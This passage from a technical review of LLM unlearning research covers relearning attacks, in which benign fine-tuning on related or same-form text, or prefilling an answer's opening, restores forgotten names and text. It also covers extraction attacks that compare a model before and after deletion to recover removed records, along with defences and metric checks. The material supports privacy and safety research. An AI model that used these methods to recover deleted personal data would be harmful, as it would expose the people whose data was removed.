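| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Fine-tuning on an essay of general facts thus closed between 43% and 91% of the gap between a model that had never trained on the excerpt and one that had memorized it. The true shares may be higher, because Hu and colleagues did not fine-tune the original model on the essay. If doing so had made that model forget some of the memorized text, the gap would be smaller.

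One prompt breaks off after the words "his best friends Ron and". The essay makes "Hermione" an easy guess for the next word, but the relearned model also reproduced the rest of the sentence exactly, which nobody could infer from the essay. On another prompt, the relearned model produced text it had memorized from elsewhere in the excerpt instead of continuing the passage. This counts as a failure, although the model still recovered forgotten text.

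Three of the unlearned models score far below the 0.14 of a model that never saw the excerpt, which is a sign of damage. In the example above, the unlearned model mostly repeated the syllable "Hed". Fine-tuning on any ordinary English might repair some of this damage and expose passages still stored in the weights. The forgetting would still be shallow in that case, but the essay's subject may have mattered less than it seems.

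### An experiment with two names

Hu and colleagues explain relearning by the way most methods define forgetting. Their losses add up a penalty for each token *x*<sub>i</sub> of a forget-set text, given the tokens before it:

$$L_u(x, w) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|} \ell_u(x_i \mid x_{<i}, w)$$

This makes each token less likely at its position in the text, but does not target the association between different parts of the text. A model that recovers one part may therefore recover another.

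To test whether fine-tuning on related text can recover unlearned names, researchers trained Llama-2-7B to memorize sequences of common English first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. They then unlearned sequences of male names until the model never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on the same sequences cut off right after "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed it. Finally, they gave the model 100 new sequences ending in "Anthony" and counted how often the pair appeared.

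| Steps of relearning | Pair seen once in training | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" rose during relearning, even though the model did not train on "Mark" in that stage. Unlearning may have suppressed both names through many of the same weight changes, so reversing those changes for "Anthony" would partly reverse them for "Mark".

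Hu and colleagues treat the number of repetitions as a measure of how strongly the two names are linked. But repeating a pair seven times also trains the model more on that pair, so the experiment cannot separate a strong link from thorough memorization. Under either explanation, the result for a pair that appears only once matters for privacy, because a detail that appears only once in the training data may be much harder to recover than a book title or a famous character.

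They also varied the fine-tuning text. Fine-tuning on sequences ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair in 100% of cases, on English female names in 20%, and on gibberish in 9%, compared with 0% without fine-tuning. Related text worked best, but even gibberish undid a little of the unlearning. Researchers disagree about what counts as related. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic.

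*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a mathematical explanation for the effect. Training on one text also shifts a model's predictions on other texts, and a related text may shift them more strongly toward the forgotten knowledge than away from it. The explanation covers GA and NPO, but only for knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning, so it could apply to the invented book titles and the memorized excerpt but not to a name that Llama-2 already knew.

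### Giving a retrained model the same fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues did not compare their results on TOFU with those of a retrained model given the same fine-tuning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) make a version of this comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They fine-tuned unlearned and retrained Llama 3.2 models on retain-set data, which concerns other authors, and averaged the results over TOFU's three splits. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word after seeing its beginning.

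| Model | 1B, before | 1B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after | 1B utility, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| GA | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.199 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.561 |

The retrained models barely changed, while every unlearned model recovered some of the forgotten answers. This strongly supports the conclusion Hu and colleagues drew from TOFU, although the fine-tuning text is different. The size of the effect varies widely, however. With NPO, the larger model's score rose only from 0.082 to 0.108, not far above the retrained model's 0.071.

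Comparing against a retrained model makes it less important to keep answers out of the fine-tuning text. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues mixed forget-set data into the fine-tuning of the smaller models, the retrained model reached only 0.071, while the GA model reached 0.401, so learning the answers during fine-tuning can explain very little of the GA model's score.

Experiments on other kinds of model show that a retrained model's behavior cannot be assumed. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, found that fine-tuning image classifiers on retained images alone raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%, which did not happen in a retrained classifier. But when *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applied the test to models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, the retrained model also recovered forgotten facts.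 Without that comparison, all of the recovery would have looked like retained knowledge.

### The cost of deeper unlearning

Relearning succeeds less often after more unlearning, so a company might unlearn for longer. Hu and colleagues do not report how well their TOFU and Harry Potter models still worked on other tasks, so their results cannot show whether this is practical. The sample outputs suggest it may not be. After 30 steps of gradient ascent, the TOFU model was already writing nonsense about Al-Kuwaiti. At the listed batch size of four, 30 steps cover only 120 of the 200 forget-set pairs, which is less than one full pass.

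In experiments by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, the smaller GA model had a utility of 0.199, about a third of the retrained model's 0.596. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 0.598 but also partly restored the forgotten answers. A company that repaired its model this way would, like an attacker, be undoing some of the unlearning.

The paper's own method zeroes the weights that matter most for the forget set relative to the retain set. With the most aggressive version, the smaller model's extraction strength rose only from 0.055 to 0.079 after the same fine-tuning, but its utility was 0.384 before fine-tuning and recovered only to 0.464. A milder version kept utility at 0.494, and its extraction strength rose from 0.099 to 0.133, about twice the retrained model's.

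*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that facts unlearned with its method, JensUn++, did not return after benign fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

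## Fine-tuning on questions of the same form about other authors

Yoon and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can bring back forgotten information even when the new text is about a different subject. Hu and colleagues had recovered forgotten book titles with text about the same authors, which suggested that the subjects had to match. In Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiments, fine-tuning on questions about entirely different authors brought back the forgotten authors' names, as long as the questions had the same form as the forgotten ones. A retrained model given the same fine-tuning never produced a forgotten name. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on other questions about the forgotten authors did not bring back their names.

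### Three levels of relevance in BLUR

The view they dispute comes mainly from *BLUR*, which fine-tuned unlearned models on text with high, middle and low relevance to the forgotten material. For Harry Potter, the high-relevance text describes the main characters, the middle text covers wizards and magic in general, and the low-relevance text is Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless pseudo-Latin filler. For RWKU, the benchmark of facts about famous people, the high-relevance text is about films and celebrities, the middle text is about car brands, and the low-relevance text is again Lorem Ipsum. The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same word order, in the fine-tuned model's answer.

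| Forget set and method | Unlearned | High relevance | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, GA | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| RWKU, GA | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

Recovery follows relevance closely on Harry Potter but less closely on RWKU. There, text about cars brought back slightly more than text about celebrities after unlearning with NPO, and the filler lowered the score for all three methods. BLUR concludes only that recovery "seems to be correlated" with relevance. It leaves TOFU out of this test, citing the difficulty of ranking how relevant a text is to invented people.

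Yoon and colleagues object that BLUR trains for a fixed number of passes, so longer texts produce more updates. They also note that recovery rises and falls during fine-tuning, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. They therefore repeated the experiment with GA and NPO, each with and without KLR. They trained on every text for the same number of steps (30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU) and reported the highest score at any step.

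Relevant text then lost most of its advantage. The moderately relevant text often did nearly as well as the highly relevant text, and on Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as both.

Equal training is clearly fairer. Reporting the highest score is more debatable, because a real attacker can't know which step will produce it. The re-run measures the most each text can recover, while BLUR's scores measure what one ordinary pass would recover. Neither experiment includes a retrained model, so we cannot calculate recovery shares.

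### Ten forgotten names and two fine-tuning sets

For their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues took a Llama-2-7B chat model fine-tuned on all of TOFU and used GA, NPO or SCRUB to make it unlearn the 5% split, which covers 10 authors. They then tested whether the model could give each author's full name. For example, it had to name the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date in 1956, and only the exact full name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, counted as correct.

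They compared two sets of fine-tuning questions:

- The same-author set has all the other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born or why he writes in his genre.
- The same-form set asks for the full names of other authors, whom the model was meant to remember. One question asks who was born in Taipei on a certain date, and the answer is Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

To measure how closely two sentences resemble each other in form, the paper uses the Levenshtein distance *d*, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other:

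$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Turning "Taipei" into "Taiwan" takes three changes, for instance, so their similarity is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The average similarity to the ten target questions is 0.2349 for the same-author set and 0.4513 for the same-form set. By two other measures, based on grammatical categories and sentence structure, the same-form set is also much closer to the target questions.

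Fine-tuning on the same-form set recovered more names than fine-tuning on the same-author set after all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of GA, about eight passes over the forget set, fine-tuning on the same-author set brought back no names however long it lasted, while fine-tuning on the same-form set brought names back within a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than GA or NPO did, but fine-tuning on the same-form set restored them completely.

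Yoon and colleagues report exact recovery rates for one unlearned model. The last column shows their control, a model retrained on the other 190 authors but not on these ten.

| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned, same-author set | Unlearned, same-form set | Retrained, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The recovery rates depend somewhat on the scoring method. With GPT-4o as the judge, 90% of the names counted as recovered after 23 steps and all of them after 35. By every measure, though, fine-tuning on the same-author set recovered almost nothing.

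This creates a problem for companies that sell fine-tuning. They could reject training data that mentions a person the model was made to forget, but they would find it much harder to justify rejecting ordinary questions about other people because of how the questions are worded.

### The retrained model recovers nothing

The names are partly guessable, so recovering them would not by itself prove that the unlearned model had kept them. GPT-4 often generated names that suited an author's birthplace, and a model can learn that pattern from the other 190 authors.

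The retrained model received the same fine-tuning and had the same chance to guess, but it produced none of the ten names with either set. The unlearned model must therefore have kept information that the retrained model never had. This is a better control than the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment on book titles, where the comparison model had not trained on any of TOFU.

With a retrained score of zero, the recovery share is at least 0.80 after 23 steps and at least 0.70 after 47. The test covers only ten names, but a difference of eight names to none is very unlikely to be due to chance.

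The control matters even more for the same-author set, which is not benign by Hu and colleagues' standard because it contains the names that the model is supposed to have forgotten. One pair even includes the statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is most of the target fact in reverse. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests put so much new information into a model that they re-teach what it had forgotten. The control shows that the same-author set did not do this. Language models often fail to reverse a fact learned in one direction, which may explain why neither model could use these statements to answer the target questions.

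Any lasting difference between an unlearned and a retrained model also matters for how "unlearning" should be defined. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving the word for methods that produce a model approximately indistinguishable from a retrained one. The unlearned and retrained models in the table look alike on the ten questions before fine-tuning, but differ after twenty-three steps of fine-tuning on harmless questions.

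Chen, Hsieh and colleagues provide independent support, since they also fine-tuned on TOFU questions about other authors (the retain set). On the 5% split, this raised the extraction strength of their smaller GA model from 0.039 to 0.276, while the retrained model stayed at 0.063. Fine-tuning on the forget set raised the GA model's score only to 0.045. However, each attack made one pass over its data, and the retain set has 19 times as many questions. Yoon and colleagues criticize the same imbalance in BLUR.

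The effect was also absent in some of Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' models. On the 1% split, the same fine-tuning barely changed the smaller GA model's score, from 0.187 to 0.185, and lowered the NPO model's score from 0.181 to 0.148.

### Unlearning suppresses the opening more than the name

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into an opening and a name. The answer about Al-Kuwaiti starts with a long phrase that introduces the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and then gives the name. The ten target answers have similar openings, but each name follows such an opening only once. Unlearning can therefore make all ten answers unlikely by suppressing the shared opening, with much less effect on the names.

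They measure this with a loss ratio,

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{name}}},$$

where each *L* is the average negative log probability of the tokens in that part of the answer. Suppose an unlearned model gives each token of the opening a probability of 1% and each token of the name 50%. The losses are 4.61 and 0.69, and the ratio is 6.6. Such a model would almost never write the answer, because it would almost never get through the opening. But if it did, it would still be fairly likely to continue with the right name.

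The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Fine-tuning on the same-form set then restored the opening, and the names returned with it. Two other measurements fit this account. In the unlearned model, the same-form set produces internal representations closer to those of the target questions than the same-author set does. Fine-tuning on the same-form set also moves the weights in a direction closer to that of training on the target questions.

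Yoon and colleagues also tested directly whether the names were easy to recover, since the ratio could be high even if unlearning had suppressed both parts heavily and the opening even more. They began the model's answer with the opening, up to the word "is", and let the model continue. It gave the correct name in about 90% of cases, even after enough unlearning that it no longer did so when asked normally.

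This is perhaps the paper's most direct evidence of shallow forgetting, because the weights do not change. The opening only repeats the birthplace and date from the question, so it adds no new information. Yoon and colleagues do not report the same test on the retrained model, but that model is unlikely to have produced such specific names. An attacker must be able to write the start of the model's answer, which is easy with public weights but not possible in every chatbot. The forgotten driving-test fee in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiment followed a similar pattern.

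Training a model to refuse seems to produce even shallower forgetting. Yoon and colleagues trained some models to answer "I don't know" and others to prefer refusals to the true answers. These models stopped giving the names sooner than those trained with GA or NPO, but a few steps of fine-tuning on the same-form set brought nearly all the names back. This fits the explanation, because refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins.

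### Paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning

If uniform wording lets a model forget the phrasing of a question instead of the fact it asks about, varying the wording should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the target questions. One rewrite of the question about Al-Kuwaiti describes someone born in Kuwait City who would later become a known author, and asks who it was. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other, then ran GA on the new forget set.

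The loss ratio now settled near 1, which means unlearning suppressed the names about as much as the openings. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the same-form set no longer recovered any names. Writing the opening into the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later. Paraphrases from Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, worked nearly as well.

These models had also lost less of their other knowledge. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the models forgetting faster and so needing fewer damaging steps. The table shows averages of three scores: ROUGE-L, the probability of the correct answer, and a version of the truth ratio in which higher is better.

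| Questions | Original forget set | Paraphrased forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Retained TOFU authors | 0.1607 | 0.3128 |
| Real authors | 0.4014 | 0.4852 |
| World facts | 0.6056 | 0.6104 |

The average for retained authors almost doubles, but from a very low level. ROUGE-L alone rises from 0.10 to 0.41, not far above the 0.36 of a Llama-2-7B model never trained on TOFU. Even with paraphrasing, the model has lost most of what it had learned about authors it was supposed to remember. Plain GA has no retain term, so a better method might do less damage.

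The improvement in robustness is still unlikely to come from general damage, because the more robust model is also less damaged. The experiment also helps to separate the effect of wording from the effect of task. The same-form questions share the wording of the target questions, but they also train the model to name a person from a birthplace and a date. When the questions are paraphrased, the task stays the same but the recovery disappears.

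However, Yoon and colleagues tested the new models with the same-form set in its old wording. Its similarity to the paraphrased questions is only 0.2241, about as low as the similarity between the same-author set and the original targets. An attacker could paraphrase too, so a stricter test would fine-tune the model on paraphrased questions about other authors.

The wording a model first learns from also affects unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, with either one description per fact or several paraphrases. Learning from paraphrases made later unlearning more effective for both GA and task vectors. In their TOFU results, Llama-2-7B trained on a single wording gave the answers it had trained on an average probability of 0.99, but paraphrased versions only 0.12. An experiment that removes one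 fixed wording may therefore be weak evidence about facts that a model has read in many forms.

### Does the finding hold outside TOFU?

Real documents rarely repeat one sentence pattern as often as TOFU does. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment on Harry Potter facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in pretraining. They applied GA to fan discussions and trivia questions, then tested the model on ten of the questions. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0.1 to 1.0.

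Fine-tuning on BLUR's passage about the main characters had little effect, although the passage fully or partly answers five of the ten target questions. Fine-tuning on new trivia about other fictional worlds had a strong effect and sometimes raised scores above those of the model before unlearning. The trivia includes a question about Frodo Baggins's birthday, for example, to match the target question about Harry Potter's.

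This is weaker evidence than the TOFU result. Yoon and colleagues chose the ten questions for their similar form, and all begin with "What is". The test therefore shows that the effect extends to facts from pretraining, but not to varied wording. BLUR's 200 Harry Potter questions are more varied, and in the re-run with them, fine-tuning on Lorem Ipsum recovered about as much as fine-tuning on any other text. Similar form can hardly explain that, but a general repair of the damaged model might.

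The scores may also reflect a better answering style rather than recovered knowledge. Llama-2-7B is a base model with no chat training, and the trivia trains it to give short, direct answers, which could explain why some scores rose above their original level. Some questions are also easy to answer without knowing the books. One answer in the fine-tuning trivia gives the message of *The Lord of the Rings* as the power of friendship and perseverance against darkness. A model could give much the same answer about Harry Potter and get a good grade. Fine-tuning the original model on the same trivia would show how much of the gain comes from style, but the paper does not report this.

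BLUR's own texts are too dissimilar from the target questions to settle the matter, with similarity scores all between 0.17 and 0.23. For Harry Potter, Lorem Ipsum scores 0.1818, slightly higher than English text about wizards at 0.1767, so scores this low probably reflect chance letter matches more than sentence structure.

Some of Hu and colleagues' results are also evidence against similar form as a general explanation. Fine-tuning on their essay about the Harry Potter characters restored memorized passages, although the essay does not resemble the novel's prose. In their experiment with first names, sequences ending in "Anthony" worked far better than lists of female names, although the two have a similar form. Fine-tuning may work best when it restores the cue that used to lead to the forgotten text, which would explain both papers' results. In TOFU that cue would be the standard opening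 of an answer, and in the experiment with first names it would be the name "Anthony".

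## Extracting deleted data by comparing the model before and after deletion

The tests so far treat the retrained model as the standard of safety because it has never seen the forget set. In *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that even a retrained model can help an attacker who has kept the original. By comparing the two models' predictions, they extracted more of the deleted text than they could from the original alone, in some cases more than twice as much. NeurIPS published the paper as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

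### How the comparison reveals removed text

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a sum. Suppose a company publishes that its employees' salaries total $1,000,000. Alice then asks it to delete her salary, and it publishes a new total of $940,000. The deletion is perfect, since the new total doesn't include her salary at all, but anyone who saw both totals can work out that she earns $60,000.

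Comparing the original and retrained models can reveal deleted data in the same way, though less precisely. Suppose a deleted medical note begins with a patient's name, and the original model gives "asthma" a probability of 30% as the diagnosis and "migraine" 25%. The original model alone suggests asthma. If the retrained model gives asthma 30% and migraine 5%, then training on the deleted notes made migraine five times as likely and left asthma unchanged, so the note probably says migraine. Wu and colleagues' method gives extra weight to such differences as it continues a text.

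The attacker needs next-token probabilities from both versions, so the method doesn't work for someone who sees only a chatbot's written answers or who first gets access after the deletion. The probabilities are easy to get when the weights are openly released, since people who downloaded the first version still have it after the developer publishes a replacement. With a closed model, the company would have to reveal token probabilities, and the attacker would need to have saved the relevant ones before the deletion. Wu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how each deleted text begins.

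### Extraction rates on MUSE, TOFU and WMDP

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on each dataset, then fine-tuned the same base models again with a tenth of the data removed. The attacker receives the question on TOFU and the first half of each sentence on the other two datasets. An extraction succeeds if the output contains every word of the true continuation in the right order. The baseline is the original model's continuation under greedy decoding.

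| Dataset and model | Retrained alone | Original alone | Both models | Both ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% | 2.2 |
| MUSE News, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 1.1 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% | 1.7 |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 1.4 |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% | 2.8 |
| WMDP, Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 1.5 |

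The extraction rate more than doubled for Phi-1.5 on News and WMDP. On TOFU, it doubled only under a looser criterion that accepts a match on 90% of the words, rising from 10.0% to 20.2%. It never doubled for Llama-2-7B. On News, the original Llama-2-7B had memorized so much that the comparison could recover less additional text. Wu and colleagues found that the advantage for Phi-1.5 also shrank when the original model trained for longer. But memorization can't explain Llama-2-7B's smaller gains on TOFU and WMDP, where the two original models leaked similar amounts.

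The differences are probably not due to chance, since the rates varied by less than one percentage point across three unlearning runs. The News figures may be slightly optimistic, because Wu and colleagues chose the contrast weight that worked best on News, and a real attacker could not check this without the deleted text. The same settings also worked on the other two datasets.

The WMDP results do not concern hazardous knowledge. The deleted sentences come from ordinary biology papers in the benchmark's retain corpus.

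A larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, showed the biggest relative gain. On TOFU, its extraction rate rose from 1.8% with the original model alone to 5.5% with both models. This is still only about 22 of 400 questions, up from 7.

### A simulated medical case

In a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,000 patient records in the format doctors use for visit notes. They then deleted 100 of these from the model by retraining it without them. The attacker, who might know a patient's name, date of birth and visit date, tries to recover the rest of the record.

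The retrained model alone reproduced none of the 100 records, the original alone reproduced 14%, and the two together reproduced 21%. One of the easy cases was the record of Hannah Gates, an invented patient who had a follow-up visit for an ovarian cyst. The original model alone reproduced most of that record, so it was exposed as soon as the company released that model. The deletion exposed only about seven more records.

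Wu and colleagues also made memorization likely by training on the records for 11 passes, compared with two or three in the other experiments. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how much could be extracted from a model that saw each record once.

### Extraction without retained knowledge

These results are not evidence of shallow forgetting, because the retrained model's recovery share is zero by definition in any test that uses only that model. Putting the two-model result for Phi-1.5 on News into the formula would give a share of (22.4 − 0.4)/(10.1 − 0.4), or 2.3. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model contains more than twice as much information as the original about articles it was never trained on.

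The original model contains the information, and the comparison makes it easier to find. The information can also be found without any deletion. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models, which had never seen the fine-tuning data. The data were synthetic documents containing false facts on five topics, such as drug approval and Roman concrete. Using only the two models' output probabilities and openings as vague as "The", they recovered exact names and numbers for most of the 20 combinations of topic and model.

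Deleting data can expose information that the original model alone did not. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, using membership inference on image classifiers retrained without some of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an attacker who saw only the original model's labels was 50.5% accurate, about the same as chance. The best attack that used both models reached 93.7%.

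The tests in this literature therefore fall into two groups, depending on which models the attacker has.

| Test | Models the attacker uses | Is success evidence of shallow forgetting? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions, once or many times | Unlearned | Yes, if the retrained model gives fewer correct answers |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | Unlearned | Yes, if the rounded retrained model recovers less |
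| Fine-tuning on related or similar text | Unlearned | Yes, if the retrained model recovers less after the same fine-tuning |
| Membership inference with Min-K% Prob | Unlearned | Only if the model still finds the text unusually predictable |
| Extraction by comparing versions | Original and unlearned | No |

In the first four tests, the retrained model serves only to interpret the results, and the attacker never touches it.

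If an attacker can recover text from the unlearned model alone, and could not have recovered it from a retrained model, the method has failed to remove some of the text's influence, and a better method could remove it. When the attacker needs the models from both before and after deletion, even perfect unlearning may not prevent extraction, and the failure lies in letting someone keep or query both. Of the three claims about incomplete forgetting, a successful comparison therefore supports only the claim that someone can extract the data, and only for an attacker with both models.

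*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) audits how well unlearning methods erase text and separately tests what an attacker can learn by comparing the model before and after unlearning.

Two recent papers show that the number of models a test uses is not enough to classify it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares the internal representations of the original and unlearned models to find information about the forget set that the unlearned model still shares with the original. This shared information is evidence of shallow forgetting, whereas Wu and colleagues' attack exploits the differences between the two models. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) uses a single model and finds a leak that does not depend on leftover knowledge. Models trained to refuse certain questions can reveal which questions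 those are, even when they score well on ordinary tests of forgetting.

### Does retraining leak more than approximate unlearning?

Wu and colleagues also applied their attack to models unlearned with GA or NPO instead of retraining. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the extraction rate was 7.0% using the original model alone and 12.0% when the retrained model was added. Adding a model unlearned with gradient difference raised the rate only to 9.0%, and the other five methods gave between 7.3% and 8.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the damage unlearning did to the models. Gradient difference left the model nearly as useful as retraining did, while the other methods roughly halved its score on the retain set. When unlearning makes a model worse at everything, its differences from the original no longer clearly show which text was deleted.

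*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for a membership attack on a very small language model, Pythia-70M. The attack identified deleted film reviews with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71% after retraining and 56% after GA.

*TRACE* (2026), a follow-up from October, reports evidence to the contrary. Its attack works without the beginnings of the deleted texts, but in its main experiments it needs the weights of both models. When eight texts at a time were deleted from Llama-2-7B, the attack recovered 90% to 96% of them exactly, on both TOFU and News and with all six unlearning methods tested. With 128 deleted texts, it recovered 71% to 74% after GA or NPO. Retraining offered much more protection. In a direct comparison, TRACE recovered about 5% of the texts exactly after retraining and about 51% after NPO.

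The two attacks probably give different results because they use different signals. TRACE uses the locations of changes in the weights. GA and NPO often leave the stored representations of words outside the training text untouched, so the changes reveal much of the deleted text's vocabulary. Retraining changes the representations of many more words, which makes that vocabulary harder to identify. When the attacker had only token probabilities, TRACE's exact recovery on News fell from 76% to 55% for a smaller model unlearned with NPO.

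TRACE searches for fluent passages to which the original model assigns high probability and the unlearned model assigns much lower probability. It therefore depends on unlearning having worked, at least superficially, so even a 95% recovery rate does not show that the unlearned model still contains the text. This dependence also explains why 4-bit quantization barely affected TRACE in the one case tested, NPO on News, where exact recovery stayed at 95%.

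### Defences and their costs

Wu and colleagues tried two defences during retraining. First, they added unrelated text to the training data so that the two models would differ for other reasons as well. Even ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text lowered the extraction rate only slightly, and it more than doubled the computation needed for retraining. Second, they added random noise to every training step, an idea borrowed from differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a model. Enough noise reduced extraction to roughly the rate possible with the original model alone, but the retrained model was then hardly better on the retain set than a model with no fine-tuning.

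No defence applied at this stage can do much better than that, because the attacker can ignore the new model and query the old one. Querying the old model alone would still extract 38.4% of the deleted passages on News with Llama-2-7B.

Adding noise during unlearning to defend against *TRACE* cut the overlap between the recovered and true texts from 0.88 to 0.41, but it also weakened the unlearning. Discarding the smallest 99% of each update's components left the overlap at 0.82. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on retained articles before release helped somewhat more as the number of articles grew, but it did not stop the attack. Qian and colleagues likewise found that existing defences had limited effect.

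Restricting access to old versions is more promising, and TRACE recommends it. A company that serves a closed model can do this, but engineers and auditors often keep earlier versions in case they need to restore or inspect them. Tiwary and colleagues' method for hiding traces also requires an earlier version. A developer that has published the old weights cannot withdraw them from people who have already downloaded them.

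Cohen and colleagues also point out that a deletion can expose the data of people who never asked for one. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries: $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000. Alice, who earns $70,000, sees a median of $50,000. She then has her own salary deleted, and the company publishes the lower of the two middle values, $40,000, which reveals another employee's salary to her.

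Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen on a much larger scale. For some specially constructed tasks, a single answer can protect everyone's data, but retraining after each deletion lets an attacker who controls a few records reconstruct almost all the others. They therefore propose a different standard, under which deletions must reveal nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first model and the deleted records already reveal. This standard protects the people who stay in the dataset, but not Alice's salary in the first example, because a company could still publish exact totals before and after a deletion.

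## Testing whether the benchmark scores detect retained knowledge

Every experiment so far relies on a score, such as ROUGE-L or the truth ratio, to tell whether a model still has the knowledge it was meant to forget. A score can miss knowledge the model has kept or indicate knowledge it never had. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) checked twelve scores for these errors, using models whose training they controlled.

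OpenUnlearning is a software framework that runs TOFU, MUSE and WMDP with shared code. The OpenUnlearning paper lists 9 unlearning methods and 16 evaluation metrics, while conference slides by Dorna and colleagues list 13 methods. More than 450 trained models are available for download. The tests of whether the metrics detect retained knowledge use TOFU's 10% split and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. TOFU normally tests a model with the same questions the model was trained on, so Dorna and colleagues reworded them.

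### Can a score tell which models learned the facts?

The first check, called faithfulness, requires models whose training history is known. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on data that included the facts about the 20 authors in the forget set. These facts appeared as the original question-answer pairs for a third of the models, as paraphrased answers for another third, and as biographies of the authors for the rest. They trained another 30 models without the facts. Some of these were trained only on data about the other 180 authors, while others were also trained on either the forget-set questions with wrong answers or biographies of celebrities.

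The models trained on wrong answers are a useful control. Their training data includes the questions, along with wrong answers written in the usual style, so a score that measures only familiarity with the phrasing will be too high for them.

Faithfulness is the probability that a score *m* ranks a random model from the first group above a random model from the second:

$$F = P\big(m(M_{\text{learned}}) > m(M_{\text{not learned}})\big)$$

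ROUGE reaches an AUC of 0.79, where 1 means perfect separation. In about a fifth of pairs, the model that never saw the facts gets the higher ROUGE score.

However, none of these 60 models had undergone unlearning. The check shows whether a score detects knowledge that is evident in a model's outputs, but *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that a model may retain knowledge after unlearning that its outputs don't reveal.

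### Does the verdict survive relearning and rounding?

The second check, robustness, addresses hidden knowledge. Dorna and colleagues started with about 400 models produced with eight unlearning methods. They discarded those that had lost more than 20% of their utility. For each score, they also discarded models whose results still indicated that they knew the facts. A developer might believe the remaining models had forgotten the facts and release them.

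They then fine-tuned each model on the forget set for one pass and did the same to a retrained model. If *m* is the score before and *m*′ the score after, the robustness to relearning is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{m'_{\text{retrained}} - m_{\text{retrained}}}{m'_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{unlearned}}},\; 1\right).$$

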